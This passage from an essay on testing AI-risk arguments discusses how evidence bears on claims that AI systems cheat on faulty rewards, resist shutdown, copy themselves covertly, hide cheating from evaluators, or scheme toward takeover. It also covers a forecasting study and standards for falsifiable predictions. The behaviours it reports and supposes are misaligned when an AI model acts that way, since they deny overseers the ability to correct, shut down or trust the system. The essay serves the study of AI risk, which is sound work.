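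| Specification error | Capable systems exploit faulty scores even when they know what people want | Already testable | Systems that understand what people want will do it | Cheating becomes rare as systems improve, even when they expect nobody to check | Strong evidence of cheating; no example close to catastrophe |
| Many possible failures | Training keeps producing unforeseen behaviour, some of it persistent and destructive | With each new generation of models | Faults are shallow, appear early and are easy to repair | Several generations of widely used agents show no persistent harmful faults, even under inspection of their inner workings | Strong evidence of surprises; less of persistence, and little of severe destruction |

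The entries for specification error and for many possible failures show why it helps to test each argument's premises separately. Developers could find cheating in every new model without learning whether cheating leads to catastrophe. A single score for the whole argument would hide that gap in the evidence.

### General arguments and the question of motives

The arguments from size and from superior capability mostly make predictions about what AI can do, how it affects the economy and who makes decisions. Checking these predictions is a poor way to find out what goals AI systems will have.

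The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows how little such predictions can settle. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate of that risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several of the worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI, not because the sceptics had convinced them.

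The institute found that one of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. It calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress did not seem to be strong tests.

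This makes sense because both groups already thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. If such AI arrived, it would be strong evidence against anyone who had expected progress to stop, but it would barely help decide which of these groups was right. They differed much more about what would come next. The median date for AI displacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

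That question bears directly on the argument from superior capability, but waiting until 2045 for the answer would be unwise. Earlier signs might include how often managers overrule an AI system's recommendations, whether a court or ministry could still function with its AI systems switched off, and whether people who lose their jobs to AI keep their political influence. These signs would help show whether gradual disempowerment was happening, but they would be weak evidence about the systems' motives, because people can hand over decisions even to perfectly obedient systems.

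The sceptics said real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking would impress them more than theory, while the worried group was most interested in how alignment research turned out. So the most informative questions for both groups were largely about particular mechanisms and dangers.

### When weak systems can't test a theory

Mechanism-specific arguments have the advantage that we can often test them early. For example, if a faulty reward makes systems cheat, some of today's systems should cheat. But when a test doesn't find the predicted behaviour, a defender of the argument can always say that the systems were too weak to show it.

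Sometimes this is a good answer. In the bottle factory example, the reward and the owner's profit rose together until production passed 100 bottles a day. A test at 80 bottles would have found no fault. Someone who had done the arithmetic could have explained why in advance, and would also have predicted exactly what should happen at 101. If production reached 200 and profit kept rising, they would have to admit they had misunderstood the factory.

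The same standard applies to AI. Before the test, the defender should say which ability or circumstance is missing, how we would know it had arrived, and what they expect to happen then. Tarsney and Carlsmith come close to this for instrumental convergence, because researchers can vary the apparent chance that resistance will succeed. If more capable models understood the situation but resisted no more often when success looked certain, Tarsney and Carlsmith's version of the argument would lose support, even without a test of a superintelligent system.

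The answer is much weaker if the missing ability changes after every failed test. A defender might first say that models need to plan, then that they need to work for days, then that they need to be able to defeat humanity. Each condition may be reasonable by itself, but if nobody stated the later ones until the earlier ones had been met, the claim has survived only because its defender keeps adding conditions.

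A related problem affects Omohundro's claim about drives, one of five well-known predictions analysed in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014). He expected drives to be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so we could describe any well-behaved system as one in which somebody had counteracted them. The claim becomes testable if it includes how much work counteracting them should take. In 2025, one clear sentence was enough to stop several models resisting shutdown. If a sentence is still enough for far more capable agents that work alone for weeks, the drive is too weak to support much of an argument. If developers need increasingly elaborate training to get the same result, Omohundro's claim will be much more plausible.

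Defenders also have to treat good and bad results from weak systems consistently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that lessons from language models might not carry over to superintelligence, because AI systems might modify themselves or be replaced by a new kind of system. If so, their six worrying cases would be weaker evidence, and so would everyone else's reassuring ones. Defenders can give a lapse more weight than a pass, as in the example with 39 passes, if they explain why the lapse was less expected, but they can't count every lapse and dismiss every pass because language models are the wrong kind of system.

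It is harder to test the suggestion that the first AI able to take over might also be the first to scheme. This suggestion predicts exactly the same good behaviour from weaker systems as we would see if no AI ever schemed. It is coherent, and it is a reason not to be too reassured by good behaviour, but that behaviour isn't evidence for it. Anyone who uses the suggestion to explain why weak models behave well needs other evidence, such as a simulated setting in which models that believe they could succeed begin to plan.

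Sceptics can protect their views in the same way. If a model misbehaves in a laboratory, they can say that the researchers entrapped it, and if it misbehaves outside, they can say that developers will soon fix it. The charge of entrapment was often fair in 2025, when researchers had closed off most of the harmless options. It doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody had set out to provoke it. Sceptics who now expect developers to fix such faults should say how long a fix should take and how often the same fault may return before they change their minds.

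Cotra's forecast about agents running hidden copies of themselves has a six-month limit, so it can be tested soon, and its failure would be some evidence against the reasoning behind it. METR's warning that a future model might hide its cheating is harder to check without deep access to a company's systems. People who share METR's worry should become less worried if evaluators with such access searched several generations of models and found no hidden cheating, using methods that had already exposed cheating other researchers had deliberately hidden.
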